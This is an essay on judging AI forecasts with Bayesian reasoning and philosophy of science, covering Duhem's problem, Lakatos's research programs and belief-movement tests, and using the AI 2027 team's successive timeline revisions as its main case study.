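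Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the shared factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all these tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

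If rival views disagree about whether several questions share one cause, the pattern of answers can be evidence. Suppose A and B each give two benchmark questions a 50 percent chance of a yes, but A implies that the answers must match and B implies that they are independent. Two yeses have a probability of 50 percent under A and 25 percent under B, so they favor A by a factor of 2, although neither answer alone would favor either view. Two noes favor A just as much, and a split result rules out A.

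### Making related forecasts fit together

People have tried to model links between forecasts since at least 1966. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* recounts that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, at the research organization RAND, built grids showing how each future event would change the probability of the others. Experts had to fill in the grids by hand, so updating them was slow.

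FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, tested an automated version. Its question set, BTF-3, contains 1,907 resolved questions, according to Epoch AI. AI agents forecast them using a frozen copy of the internet, so they can't look up the answers. A reviewing model then groups related questions into themes, chooses one picture of the world for each theme, and revises forecasts that don't fit it. It reviews the questions in order of forecast date so that later information can't influence earlier forecasts.

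FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives an example of what the reviewing model checks for. An agent might put an 8 percent chance on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine, and 7 percent on it invading Austria. These forecasts are mathematically consistent, but they imply that if Russia invades any such countries, there is an 88 percent chance that Austria will be among them. A sensible revision would lower the Austria forecast a lot and raise the broader one a little.

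The revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents tested, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The gains are small, though 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place on FutureSearch's leaderboard. Most questions had no related questions to compare with. Among the forecasts that the reviewing model changed, the average gain was 0.0048. More consistent agents, whose forecasts needed less revision, also tended to be more accurate before revision (rank correlation 0.85).

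The test supports looking for shared causes, since doing so improved the individual forecasts. But FutureSearch scored each forecast separately, so the test doesn't show whether the agents gave the right probabilities to combinations of answers, which a Bayes factor for a whole record requires. FutureSearch also acknowledges that a set of forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong, though it considers this unlikely when each forecast is reasonable by itself. The risk may be greater for a worldview, whose holders derive many forecasts from a few general claims. If one of those claims is wrong, many of the forecasts will fail together, and a scorer who treats them as independent will count the same mistake several times.

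### Does variety always help?

If similar questions tend to provide overlapping evidence, a record that covers several subjects should be more informative than one that covers a single subject. Philosophers call the general claim that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal, the variety-of-evidence thesis.

Claveau and Grenier show that the thesis has exceptions. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts at 50 percent and has two testable consequences. Each has a 33 percent chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. A source has a 75 percent chance of being reliable, and otherwise it always gives positive reports or always gives negative ones. A positive report about the first consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79 percent. Another report from the same source about the same consequence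 leaves it at 79 percent. A positive report from that source about the second consequence is more varied evidence, but it lowers the probability to 67 percent.

This happens because both consequences are fairly unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. When the source reports both, the better explanation is that it always gives positive reports, and the probability that it does so rises from 8 percent to 67 percent. Something similar could happen if an AI developer announced success on one very hard test and then on an unrelated one, having graded both itself. The second announcement might do more to raise doubts about the grading than to confirm a general advance.

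Independent sources don't always remove the exception. In another example, two sources that each have a 50 percent chance of being reliable raise the probability of a hypothesis to 85 percent if they report on the same consequence, and to 79 percent if they report on different ones. But variety of consequences helped in most of the cases Claveau and Grenier examined. Less variety did better in 28 percent of the possible settings with one source and 18 percent with two independent sources. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

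Repeating a test with the same instrument can also help when nobody knows whether the instrument works. Pilditch and colleagues explain a result by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which repeated positive results from one device make it less likely that the device is producing noise. This can outweigh the benefit of using a second device. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) replies that this result depends on treating an unreliable device as random. If the device is biased in one direction, fully independent sources provide stronger evidence than fully dependent ones. Between these extremes, however, more independence does not always make the evidence stronger. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, disputes these intermediate cases because he finds the measure of independence they rely on inconsistent.

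In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues against defining useful variety as probabilistic independence. He prefers an approach based on Paul Horwich's work, in which varied evidence is valuable because it eliminates rival explanations. A practical test for a new AI question is therefore whether its answer could eliminate a rival explanation. Zhu found that benchmarks imitating paid work did not form a separate factor from academic ones, so adding them to a record may provide less variety than their subject matter suggests. Epoch AI proposes looking for an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether it also follows the general factor. A high score there would be hard to explain by targeted training, which could still explain a high score on another popular benchmark.

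## Blaming the core thesis or an auxiliary assumption

A broad thesis about AI rarely yields a forecast by itself. To get from scaling sufficiency to "a model will score 85 percent on this programming test by June", a forecaster must also assume that companies will keep buying chips, that no law will stop them, and that the test measures programming skill. These are auxiliary assumptions. If the thesis and these assumptions together guarantee a result that doesn't occur, at least one of them is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Supporters of the thesis tend to blame an auxiliary assumption, while critics tend to blame the thesis.

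Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. His *Physical Theory and Experiment* gives the example of Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. His result showed that something in Newton's system was wrong, but the error could have been in the assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles. Duhem thought physicists could have built another projectile theory to fit the result if they had cared to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart as a watchmaker does a watch, and so has to infer the illness from its effects on the whole body.

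In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2018) survey the proposed solutions and agree with Duhem that logic alone can't show which premise to blame. Every solution they examine uses further information about the premises.

### Newton's theory and the Moon

The philosopher Jon Dorling published the best-known Bayesian solution in 1979. His example comes from the nineteenth century, when astronomers could not fully explain why the Moon seemed to be speeding up. Newtonian theory conflicted with the observed rate if tidal friction, which slows the Earth's rotation, was assumed to be too weak to matter. Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer had a credence of 0.9 in the theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary assumption, and treated the two as independent.

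He then estimated how likely the observation was under each combination of assumptions. If Newton was right and tidal friction didn't matter, the observation was impossible. If tidal friction did matter, he put the chance of an effect of the right size and direction at 1 in 20, whether or not Newton was right. If Newton was wrong and tidal friction didn't matter, he estimated that only about 2 percent of rival theories, weighted by plausibility, would produce such an effect. Multiplying that by the same 1 in 20 chance of the right size and direction gives 1 in 1,000.

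| Newtonian theory | Tidal friction negligible | Credence before | Likelihood | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 54% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| true | false | 36% | 0.050 | 0.01800 | 89.7% |
| false | true | 6% | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.3% |
| false | false | 4% | 0.050 | 0.00200 | 10.0% |

Credence in Newtonian theory falls from 90 to 89.7 percent, while credence in the auxiliary assumption collapses from 60 to 0.3 percent.

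Dorling at first thought that the theory's higher starting credence was essential to this result, but in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) he found that it mattered much less. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.9, they fall to 0.56 and 0.07. The figure of 1 in 20 cancels out. The decisive input is the 2 percent, because it means that Newton's rivals could hardly explain the Moon's motion either. The observation had a probability of 0.0200 if Newton was right and 0.0206 if he was wrong, a Bayes factor of 0.97. If every rival had predicted an effect of this kind, the factor would have been 0.4, and credence in the theory would have fallen to 78 percent.

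Newton's theory survived because its rivals did no better, and the collapse of the auxiliary assumption is a separate result. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Marx's followers could blame an auxiliary assumption, such as that employers would not become more generous, but rival theories had predicted that living standards would rise. Failed forecasts about AI usually resemble Marx's case more than Newton's, because someone with a rival view thought the failure likely.

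The same lunar data had earlier seemed to support Newton's theory because Laplace made a mathematical error. If his calculation had been right, credence in the theory would have risen to 99.6 percent, according to *The Duhem Problem* (2018). That would have multiplied the odds by 30, while the failure divided them by only 1.03. On these figures, one such success would outweigh more than a hundred such failures if each failure involved a new auxiliary assumption. Dorling warned against using this argument to ignore refutations in general. He thought it applied only if the theory was already much more probable than not and no plausible rival could readily explain the result.

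Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that swapping the figures for the theory and the auxiliary assumption would reverse the verdict, so the calculation can't show whether scientists blamed the right one. She distinguishes having positive grounds to blame an assumption from merely being unable to rule out that it failed. In her view, the Moon's motion alone left astronomers unable to rule out failure, whereas a credence of 0.3 percent in the assumption implies positive grounds to blame it. A Bayesian can reply that the figure follows from the inputs, but then the argument depends entirely on them. Howson and Urbach, for example, used similar inputs to defend chemists who believed William Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights were multiples of hydrogen's. Although the hypothesis was false, credence in it fell only from 90 to 88 percent when measurements disagreed.

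### Strevens's general treatment

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that solutions like Dorling's avoid Duhem's problem, because they rely on other effects the evidence may have on the theory. He proposed to isolate the effect of learning that a theory T and an auxiliary assumption X are not both true:

P(T given not both) = P(T) × (1 − P(X given T)) ÷ (1 − P(T and X))

The formula for X is the same with the letters swapped. With Dorling's starting credences, the theory falls to 78 percent and the auxiliary assumption to 13 percent. Dorling's own method gives the same results when every rival explains the observation, because the observation is then equally likely in three of the four cases and only rules out the fourth, where the theory and the auxiliary assumption are both true.

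Under Strevens's formula, when a prediction fails, the premise that was more probable beforehand always loses less probability. He therefore recommends testing a theory with the most secure auxiliary assumptions available, since otherwise a failure will count mostly against those assumptions. This advice is also useful for predictions drawn from a worldview. For instance, a question that depends on one company's release schedule is a poor test of a thesis about what scaling can achieve.

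Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that evidence which meets Strevens's condition has no effect beyond refuting the combination, and that real evidence often does. In their example, T says that the winning lottery ticket is one of numbers 1 to 5 or number 11, and X says that it is one of numbers 4 to 9. Each covers six tickets, so they start out equally probable. The evidence is that the winner is one of numbers 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. This rules out numbers 4 and 5, the only tickets on which T and X are both true, but it also rules out number 11. T is left with three of the seven possible tickets and X with four, so their probabilities become 43 and 57 percent, whereas Strevens's formula would have kept them equal.

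Dietrich and Honenberger report that Strevens doesn't deny that such cases exist. He replies that he offered the formula only for cases where the evidence affects the two premises mainly by refuting their combination. That makes the lottery a serious limit on his method rather than a counterexample to it. Dietrich and Honenberger prefer Dorling's approach because it can use more of the available information, and *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two methods, also favors Dorling's. When an AI forecast fails, people usually know what happened instead, and rival views may have given that outcome very different probabilities.

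### When the excuse was already in the forecast

On question 5 of the six-question record, view A gave a yes 90 percent, view B gave it 55 percent, and the answer was no. A's supporters might reply that their thesis is sound but that an auxiliary assumption failed. Suppose they had 90 percent credence in that assumption beforehand, and expected a yes with probability 0.98 if it held and 0.18 if it failed. Their forecast was then

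0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90

After the no, their credence that the assumption held should fall to 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 18 percent, so they are right to think that it probably failed. But A's Bayes factor on the question is still 0.10 ÷ 0.45, or 2/9, because the 10 percent that A gave to a no already included the chance that the assumption would fail. Cases where it failed made up 8.2 points of that 10 percent, and reducing the penalty because the assumption probably failed would count those cases twice.

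If A's supporters had instead forgotten about the assumption and announced 98 percent, the factor for their forecast would be 0.02 ÷ 0.45, or about 1/22. If a scorer can show that working out the thesis properly beforehand would have given only 90 percent, the scorer should apply the factor of 2/9 to the thesis and count the rest of the loss against the forecasters.

### When an excuse reduces the loss

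Blaming an auxiliary assumption can reduce the loss of credence in A if evidence other than the miss shows that the assumption failed. Both views then have to be compared given that failure. Suppose B's supporters also had 90 percent credence in the assumption, and expected a yes with probability 0.60 if it held and 0.10 if it failed, which gives their overall forecast of 55 percent. If an investigation shows that the assumption failed, a no had a probability of 0.82 under A and 0.90 under B. The miss then multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.91 instead of 0.22, and credence in A after all six questions is 76 percent instead of 44 percent.

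If the investigation shows that the assumption held, a resolution of no had a probability of only 0.02 under A and 0.40 under B. The factor falls to 0.05, and credence in A falls to 15 percent. Anyone who blames the assumption is therefore predicting that a check would show it failed. After the miss, the probability that the assumption failed is 82 percent under A and only 20 percent under B, so a check is a good test of the two views. The factor remains 2/9 until someone does the check.

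When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They then found Neptune with a telescope, which supported their choice with evidence independent of Uranus's path. Gershman (2019) cites Neptune to show that assumptions introduced to save a theory can also lead to discoveries.

The failure of an assumption may itself be evidence about the views. In the example, the assumption had a 10 percent chance of failing under both views, so its failure did not favor either. If failure had been more likely under B than under A, the scorer would have to include that difference as well.

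### Stock excuses in AI forecasting

**The law changed.** A change in the law is easy to verify, so this excuse often passes the first part of the test. The harder part is determining whether either view expected the change. Suppose the auxiliary assumption on question 5 was that no new law would delay the release of advanced models, and that A gave such a law a 10 percent chance while B gave it 40. The law's passage then favors B by a factor of 4. If A gave a yes an 18 percent chance under such a law and B gave it 10, the factor for the law and the miss together is (0.10 ÷ 0.40) × (0.82 ÷ 0.90), or 0.23. This is almost the same as the original 2/9, so the excuse barely helps A. A forecaster who worries about new laws can avoid the problem by making the forecast conditional on there being none, so that a new law cancels the question for both sides.

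**The benchmark was flawed.** The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a way to check an instrument independently of the disputed result. Dietrich and Honenberger illustrate it with two microscopes, each used to view 100 cells known to be stained and 100 known to be unstained. One microscope makes 6 of the stained cells look unstained, and the other 14. People can test a benchmark's grading software the same way, by giving it solutions already known to be right or wrong. A model that solved 90 percent of the tasks would score about 85 percent if the software had the first microscope's error rates, and 78 percent if it had the second's.

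A forecast of 88 percent that failed because of errors in the test would deserve a much smaller penalty, but the scorer must also work out what the rival view implied for the flawed test. Errors can also raise scores, as when the answers have leaked into a model's training data. Inspecting only the benchmarks that a view got wrong will therefore reveal only the flaws that help that view.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years (The Star, *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025). In 2025 he said that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The New Republic quotes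 him as saying in the original forecast that it might take ten years, so he had already allowed for some delay.

Hinton was right about the direction for software, which has become more useful for reading scans. But his advice about training implied that the number of radiologists would fall, and an economist told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent over ten years. Narrowing the forecast to image analysis removes this failure only if the original forecast was that narrow.

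An event that happens later than a view predicted can still favor that view. Dorling makes a similar point about a Marxist who correctly predicts an unlikely revolution but gets its date wrong. Suppose view A gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening within five years, 30 percent in the five years after that, and 10 percent later or never, while view B gives 5, 10 and 85 percent. If the event happens in year eight, it favors A by a factor of 3. If A had instead given 90 percent to the first five years and only 5 percent to the next five, the same event would favor B by a factor of 2. Under A's original probabilities, if the event hasn't happened after ten years, the evidence favors B by a factor of 8.5.

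The excuse that an event will just come later than predicted is easier to judge when it includes new dates, because without them it can never be proven wrong. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, but the AI Futures Project found progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. The project calculated that if AI continued to advance at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. When it also allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

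Some scorers give partial credit for forecasts that almost came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its forecasts. Its score is 48 percent if only full hits count and 57 percent if each partial hit earns half a point. A fixed half point can give a near miss too much credit or too little.

Dorling discusses the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could explain why. Physicists still took the result as strong evidence that such currents cause magnetism, because an effect that close to the prediction was very unlikely if magnetism had some other cause. Quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

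Most near misses in AI forecasting lend less support to the view behind them because rival views also predicted something close. *AI 2027* projected a score for August 2025 on a test of how well AI can operate a computer, and *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that a system passed that score on October 3. This near miss would favor *AI 2027* over a view that predicted the score for 2027, but not over one that predicted it for autumn 2025.

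## Judging a view that keeps being revised

People who hold a broad view about AI for several years usually revise it. Each revision can look sensible by itself, but someone who adjusts a view after every surprise can keep it whatever happens, so it helps to judge the revisions as a series. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, proposed the best-known way to do this. The *AI 2027* team is a useful test case because it published five sets of forecasts between April 2025 and November 2026.

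### Progressive and degenerating programs

In a 1970 paper, Lakatos accepted Duhem's point that scientists can save a theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption, and he thought they were often right to do so. He therefore judged research programs, which are sequences of theories that share central claims. He called those claims the hard core and the changeable assumptions around them the protective belt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives Newton's physics as an example. Its hard core, the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, doesn't by itself predict anything an astronomer could see. Astronomers also need assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, and they change those assumptions when a planet strays from its predicted path.

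A program is progressive if each new version predicts facts that the previous one didn't, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. The predicted facts also have to be surprising, so a prediction doesn't count if it also follows from a rival program or from common sense.

Lakatos's model of success is the predicted return of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate the comet's orbit from part of its path, and the comet returned after his death, about when he had predicted. Someone without the theory might have noticed that a comet appeared every 70-odd years, but could not have predicted when and where it would return nearly as well.

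Lakatos's example of failure is Marxism. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. Instead, the revolution happened in Russia, and China and the Soviet Union later came into conflict. Marxists explained both events, but Lakatos complained that they had invented the explanations afterwards and that these led to no new discoveries.

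The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose a forecaster expected human-level AI by 2025 and now says that it needs more computation than people thought. If the forecaster says how much more, and what systems trained with half that amount should be able to do, others can check the revised view soon. If the forecaster only moves the date to 2035, the revision accommodates the failed prediction but leaves others with nothing to check for years.

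### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists can't use these standards to decide when to abandon a program, because the standards set no time limit. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating program can recover. Copernicus's theory that the Earth circles the Sun implied that nearby stars should seem to shift over the year, but no one could detect the shift for nearly three centuries, until astronomers measured it in 1838. Feyerabend asked why scientists who may wait for a recovery shouldn't wait a little longer. If Lakatos set a deadline, he would be making the same mistake as philosophers who would drop a theory at its first failure.

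Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to judge a program's record so far, not advice on what scientists should do next. They may reasonably stick with a degenerating program if they publicly admit its poor record, but journals may reject their papers and foundations may refuse to fund their work. Feyerabend took this reply as a surrender because it lets scientists do almost anything.

The lack of a deadline is less of a problem for someone who has a credence to revise. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound program has a 50 percent chance each year of a confirmed surprising prediction, that an unsound one has a 20 percent chance, and that the years are independent. Each year without a success multiplies the odds that the program is sound by 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 0.625. Five such years lower a credence of 50 percent to 9 percent. No single year settles the question, and a late success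 can still raise the credence, but it falls further with each year that passes without one.

### What makes a prediction novel

Lakatos at first counted a prediction as novel only if nobody knew the fact beforehand. Astronomers, for example, had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. When Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the correct figure in 1915, most physicists considered this strong support, but under Lakatos's rule it would not count.

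In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if the theory was not designed to explain it. On this definition, Mercury's orbit can support Einstein's theory. Lakatos adopted this definition, but it seems to make the strength of evidence depend on what a scientist was thinking about, which can be hard to find out and may not matter.

John Worrall, another philosopher from Lakatos's circle, asked instead whether scientists had used the fact to build the theory, such as by setting an adjustable quantity to match it. If they had, the theory would have fitted the fact whatever its value, so the fit doesn't test the core. Worrall accepted that such a fact still supports one version of the theory over others. For example, a forecaster may assume that AI's abilities double every four months because recent data show that rate. The data then support the four-month version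 over a six-month one, but they don't support the forecaster's claim that this growth will end in full automation.

### Prediction and overfitting

In a 2004 paper, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a more practical reason to value prediction. Building a theory to fit known facts, called accommodation, risks overfitting. A flexible theory can match the accidental quirks of past data and then predict badly. They compare a scientist who fits a theory to all the data with one who fits a theory to half the data and correctly predicts the rest. The successful prediction is evidence that the second scientist didn't overfit.

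It is only indirect evidence, though. If we can see how the first scientist built the theory, we can check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a criterion from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting version − number of adjustable quantities

Suppose a straight line with two adjustable quantities fits a set of past benchmark scores with a log-likelihood of −20, and a curve with six fits them with −18. The curve fits better, but subtracting one for each adjustable quantity gives the line a score of −22 and the curve a score of −24, so the line should predict better. A scientist who makes this correction can safely use all the data, and may do better than one who holds half of it back.

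On the Bayesian view, only likelihoods and prior credences matter, so when someone wrote down a theory is irrelevant in itself. Bayesian verdicts still agree with Lakatos's more often than one might expect. A surprising prediction is one that was unlikely on rival views, so its success gives a large Bayes factor, while a version picked to fit the data adds little to a view's marginal likelihood. The two accounts differ over facts that were already known, because a Bayesian gives a view full credit for such a fact if the view's core made it likely without adjustment.

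If the people who hold a view didn't record beforehand how probable they thought each version was, a successful forecast is the best available sign that they didn't adjust the view to fit the outcome.

Overfitting is hard to check for directly. The *AI 2027* team's main forecasting model, for example, has 33 parameters. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, presents a rival model with 8. Akaike's penalty doesn't apply neatly to this comparison, because the *AI 2027* team set many of the 33 by intuition instead of fitting them to data. But people can adjust intuitive guesses too, even unconsciously, until a model gives a date that seems right.

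### How much should a credence move?

Lakatos's account deals with the content of revisions. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that ignores content and looks only at the numbers. They measure how far a credence p travels by adding up its squared changes:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (p_T − p_{T−1})²

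They measure uncertainty at any time as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian,

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

In other words, people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up correspondingly more certain.

The proof starts with a single change from p₀ to p₁, for which the movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p₀ − 1) × (p₀ − p₁). Today's credence must equal the average of tomorrow's possible credences, so p₀ − p₁ averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

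As an example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps track of the probability that both will land heads.

| Tosses | Chance | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails first | 1/2 | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and ends at zero.

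Credences that consistently move too much suggest that a forecaster overreacts to news or neglects what was already known, while credences that consistently move too little suggest that the forecaster underreacts or tends to read news as confirmation. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who revises an AI forecast every quarter could therefore overreact to ordinary quarters and underreact to an extraordinary one.

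A single series can't settle whether a forecaster is updating properly, because the rule concerns averages. In the coin example, every possible series has either more or less movement than 3/16, although the observer never makes a mistake. Only extreme movement is strong evidence of a mistake. For a question that starts at 50 percent, the expected total movement is 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding about 2.07. Their calculations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. A forecaster would have to swing between 30 and 70 percent about eight times to exceed even 1.31.

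Too little movement in one series proves nothing. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and each day there is a tiny chance that he makes one. If he never does, a perfect forecaster's credence that he will win rises to 100 percent in steps so small that the sum of their squares is close to zero. Credence that scaling is sufficient could rise in the same way if AI progress continued without a major surprise.

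The test also doesn't show whether a forecaster has the right model of the world. Someone who updates correctly within a mistaken model will pass unless the answers eventually reveal the mistake. To apply the test to a series of expected dates, one also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was about each date. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected dates, however volatile, could be likely for some Bayesian, because dates, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale. Forecasters often publish only their median dates, which provide even less information.

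### The *AI 2027* team's five forecasts

The forecasts below are for AI that can match or beat the top human experts in almost every kind of mental work. The last column lists the claims that did the most to make each version testable.

| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change | New claim that people could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) | First version | AI speeds up AI research on a dated path through 2027 |
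| December 2025 | Late 2030 and early 2035 | Mostly corrections to the model | A slowdown is more likely than not within a year or two (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier for both | Faster progress on coding than expected | The length of coding tasks that AI can do doubles every 4 to 4.5 months |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods and data | Under 4% chance that AI will be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November |
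| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's estimate of a speed-up | AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 |

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely year. Several newspapers later compared that year with the medians of the next version, which made the change look larger than it was, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, and he had already moved it to 2028 when the scenario was published.

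The next version, in December 2025, used a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's central estimates, it moved the date for superhuman coding AI from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, partly because the old model had a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Slower growth in computation and staff added a year, and so did accounting for the computation that experiments need. Revised estimates added the last year, but only about 0.6 of a year came from AI's measured progress being slower than expected.

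This revision is hard to place in Lakatos's scheme because the team was mainly correcting its own errors, not explaining away a failed prediction. Kokotajlo also wrote down what would change his mind. He would expect human-level AI sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026 or if benchmark trends kept their pace, and later if revenue only doubled. Having these conditions in writing makes it harder to treat every result as confirmation.

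In the same post, Kokotajlo broke a different rule by saying that he had private information favoring earlier dates and expected his next update to go that way. As in Carlsmith's example, a Bayesian can predict the direction of an update if a small chance of a large move the other way balances it. But Kokotajlo mentioned no such chance, and a Bayesian would have updated on the private information immediately.

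**April 2026.** The next update, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), did bring the dates forward. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of all coding at an AI company moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their forecasts depend on METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete with a given reliability. Both had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months, which means it grows 8-fold in a year instead of 4.5-fold. This was a bolder prediction, but it came from extending the same data that had just proved the old assumption wrong.

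Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation required, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change moves the date of full automation about six months earlier without adding any new prediction about the months before that date. In Lakatos's terms, the faster doubling time is potentially progressive, while the lower requirement only adjusts the protective belt.

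In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to forecast when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The predicted dates hardly changed, but the forecasts now depended on more quantities that outsiders could track. The team also made the forecasts conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development.

**November 2026.** Three months later this version failed badly. From METR's report on progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance. The team responded partly with pure accommodation, keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure. In those simulations, the median date for an AI that could replace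 the best human researchers was February 2027. When the team also required the simulations to show a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later again. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong.

But the revision also made bold predictions. Simple extrapolations of various trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and everyone on the team now expects AI to pass this milestone in 2027. Many informed people disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects very fast progress but puts the chance of AI passing the milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

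### Is the series progressive?

The belief-movement test reveals little about these revisions, because the team mostly published medians and changed its milestones along the way. Suppose Kokotajlo's credence that AI would match top experts by the end of 2028 was 55 percent in April 2025, and then 35, 45, 47 and 75 percent at the four revisions. (These invented figures roughly fit his published dates.) The movement is 0.13, while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.06. That is twice the movement a Bayesian would expect on average, but far below the limit for a single series. The total will be 0.19 if such AI arrives by the deadline and 0.69 if it doesn't, and neither would be suspicious.

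Mowshowitz suspects the opposite fault, that many people updated too little earlier and are now catching up, since AI companies had already been reporting faster progress. Readers can't settle this from the numbers either, because a jump looks the same whether the evidence was new or the forecaster had neglected it.

Lakatos's criteria give a clearer answer, but that answer depends on which claims belong to the hard core. The team says it still believes, as it did in April 2025, that superintelligence will eventually exist and might come soon, and that nobody can confidently name the year. With a core that weak, almost no record could count against the program. A more informative core is the claim that AI will greatly speed up AI research and that this will quickly lead to superhuman systems.

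On that reading, the program has one impressive success. The April 2025 scenario gave dates for a growing speed-up of AI research, which people with rival views considered much less likely. If METR's estimate is right, AI is now five months ahead of that part of the scenario. This is the kind of surprising fact Lakatos wanted a program to predict. The program also looks better than Lakatos's Marxists because its supporters published numbers, admitted mistakes and moved their dates in both directions.

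However, the successful prediction came from the original version, and the team had since retreated from it. In December 2025 the team lowered its estimate of AI's early effect on research, which then turned out larger than the new model allowed. Kokotajlo expected progress to slow, but it sped up. The April and November revisions were mainly responses to data that had contradicted the preceding versions. None of the later versions has yet had a surprising new prediction clearly confirmed, although the August version had only three months for that to happen. Many of the scenario's other successes came from extending trends that rivals also expected to continue. The AI Futures Project also estimates that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions is still only 75 percent of the predicted pace, up from its earlier estimate of 65 percent.

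The surprise in November can still favor the core over its rivals. Suppose the team's model gave the speed-up a 4 percent chance and a skeptical view gave it 1 percent. The result then favors the team's view by a factor of 4. But if a rival view had given it a 40 percent chance, the result would favor that rival over the team's view by a factor of 10.

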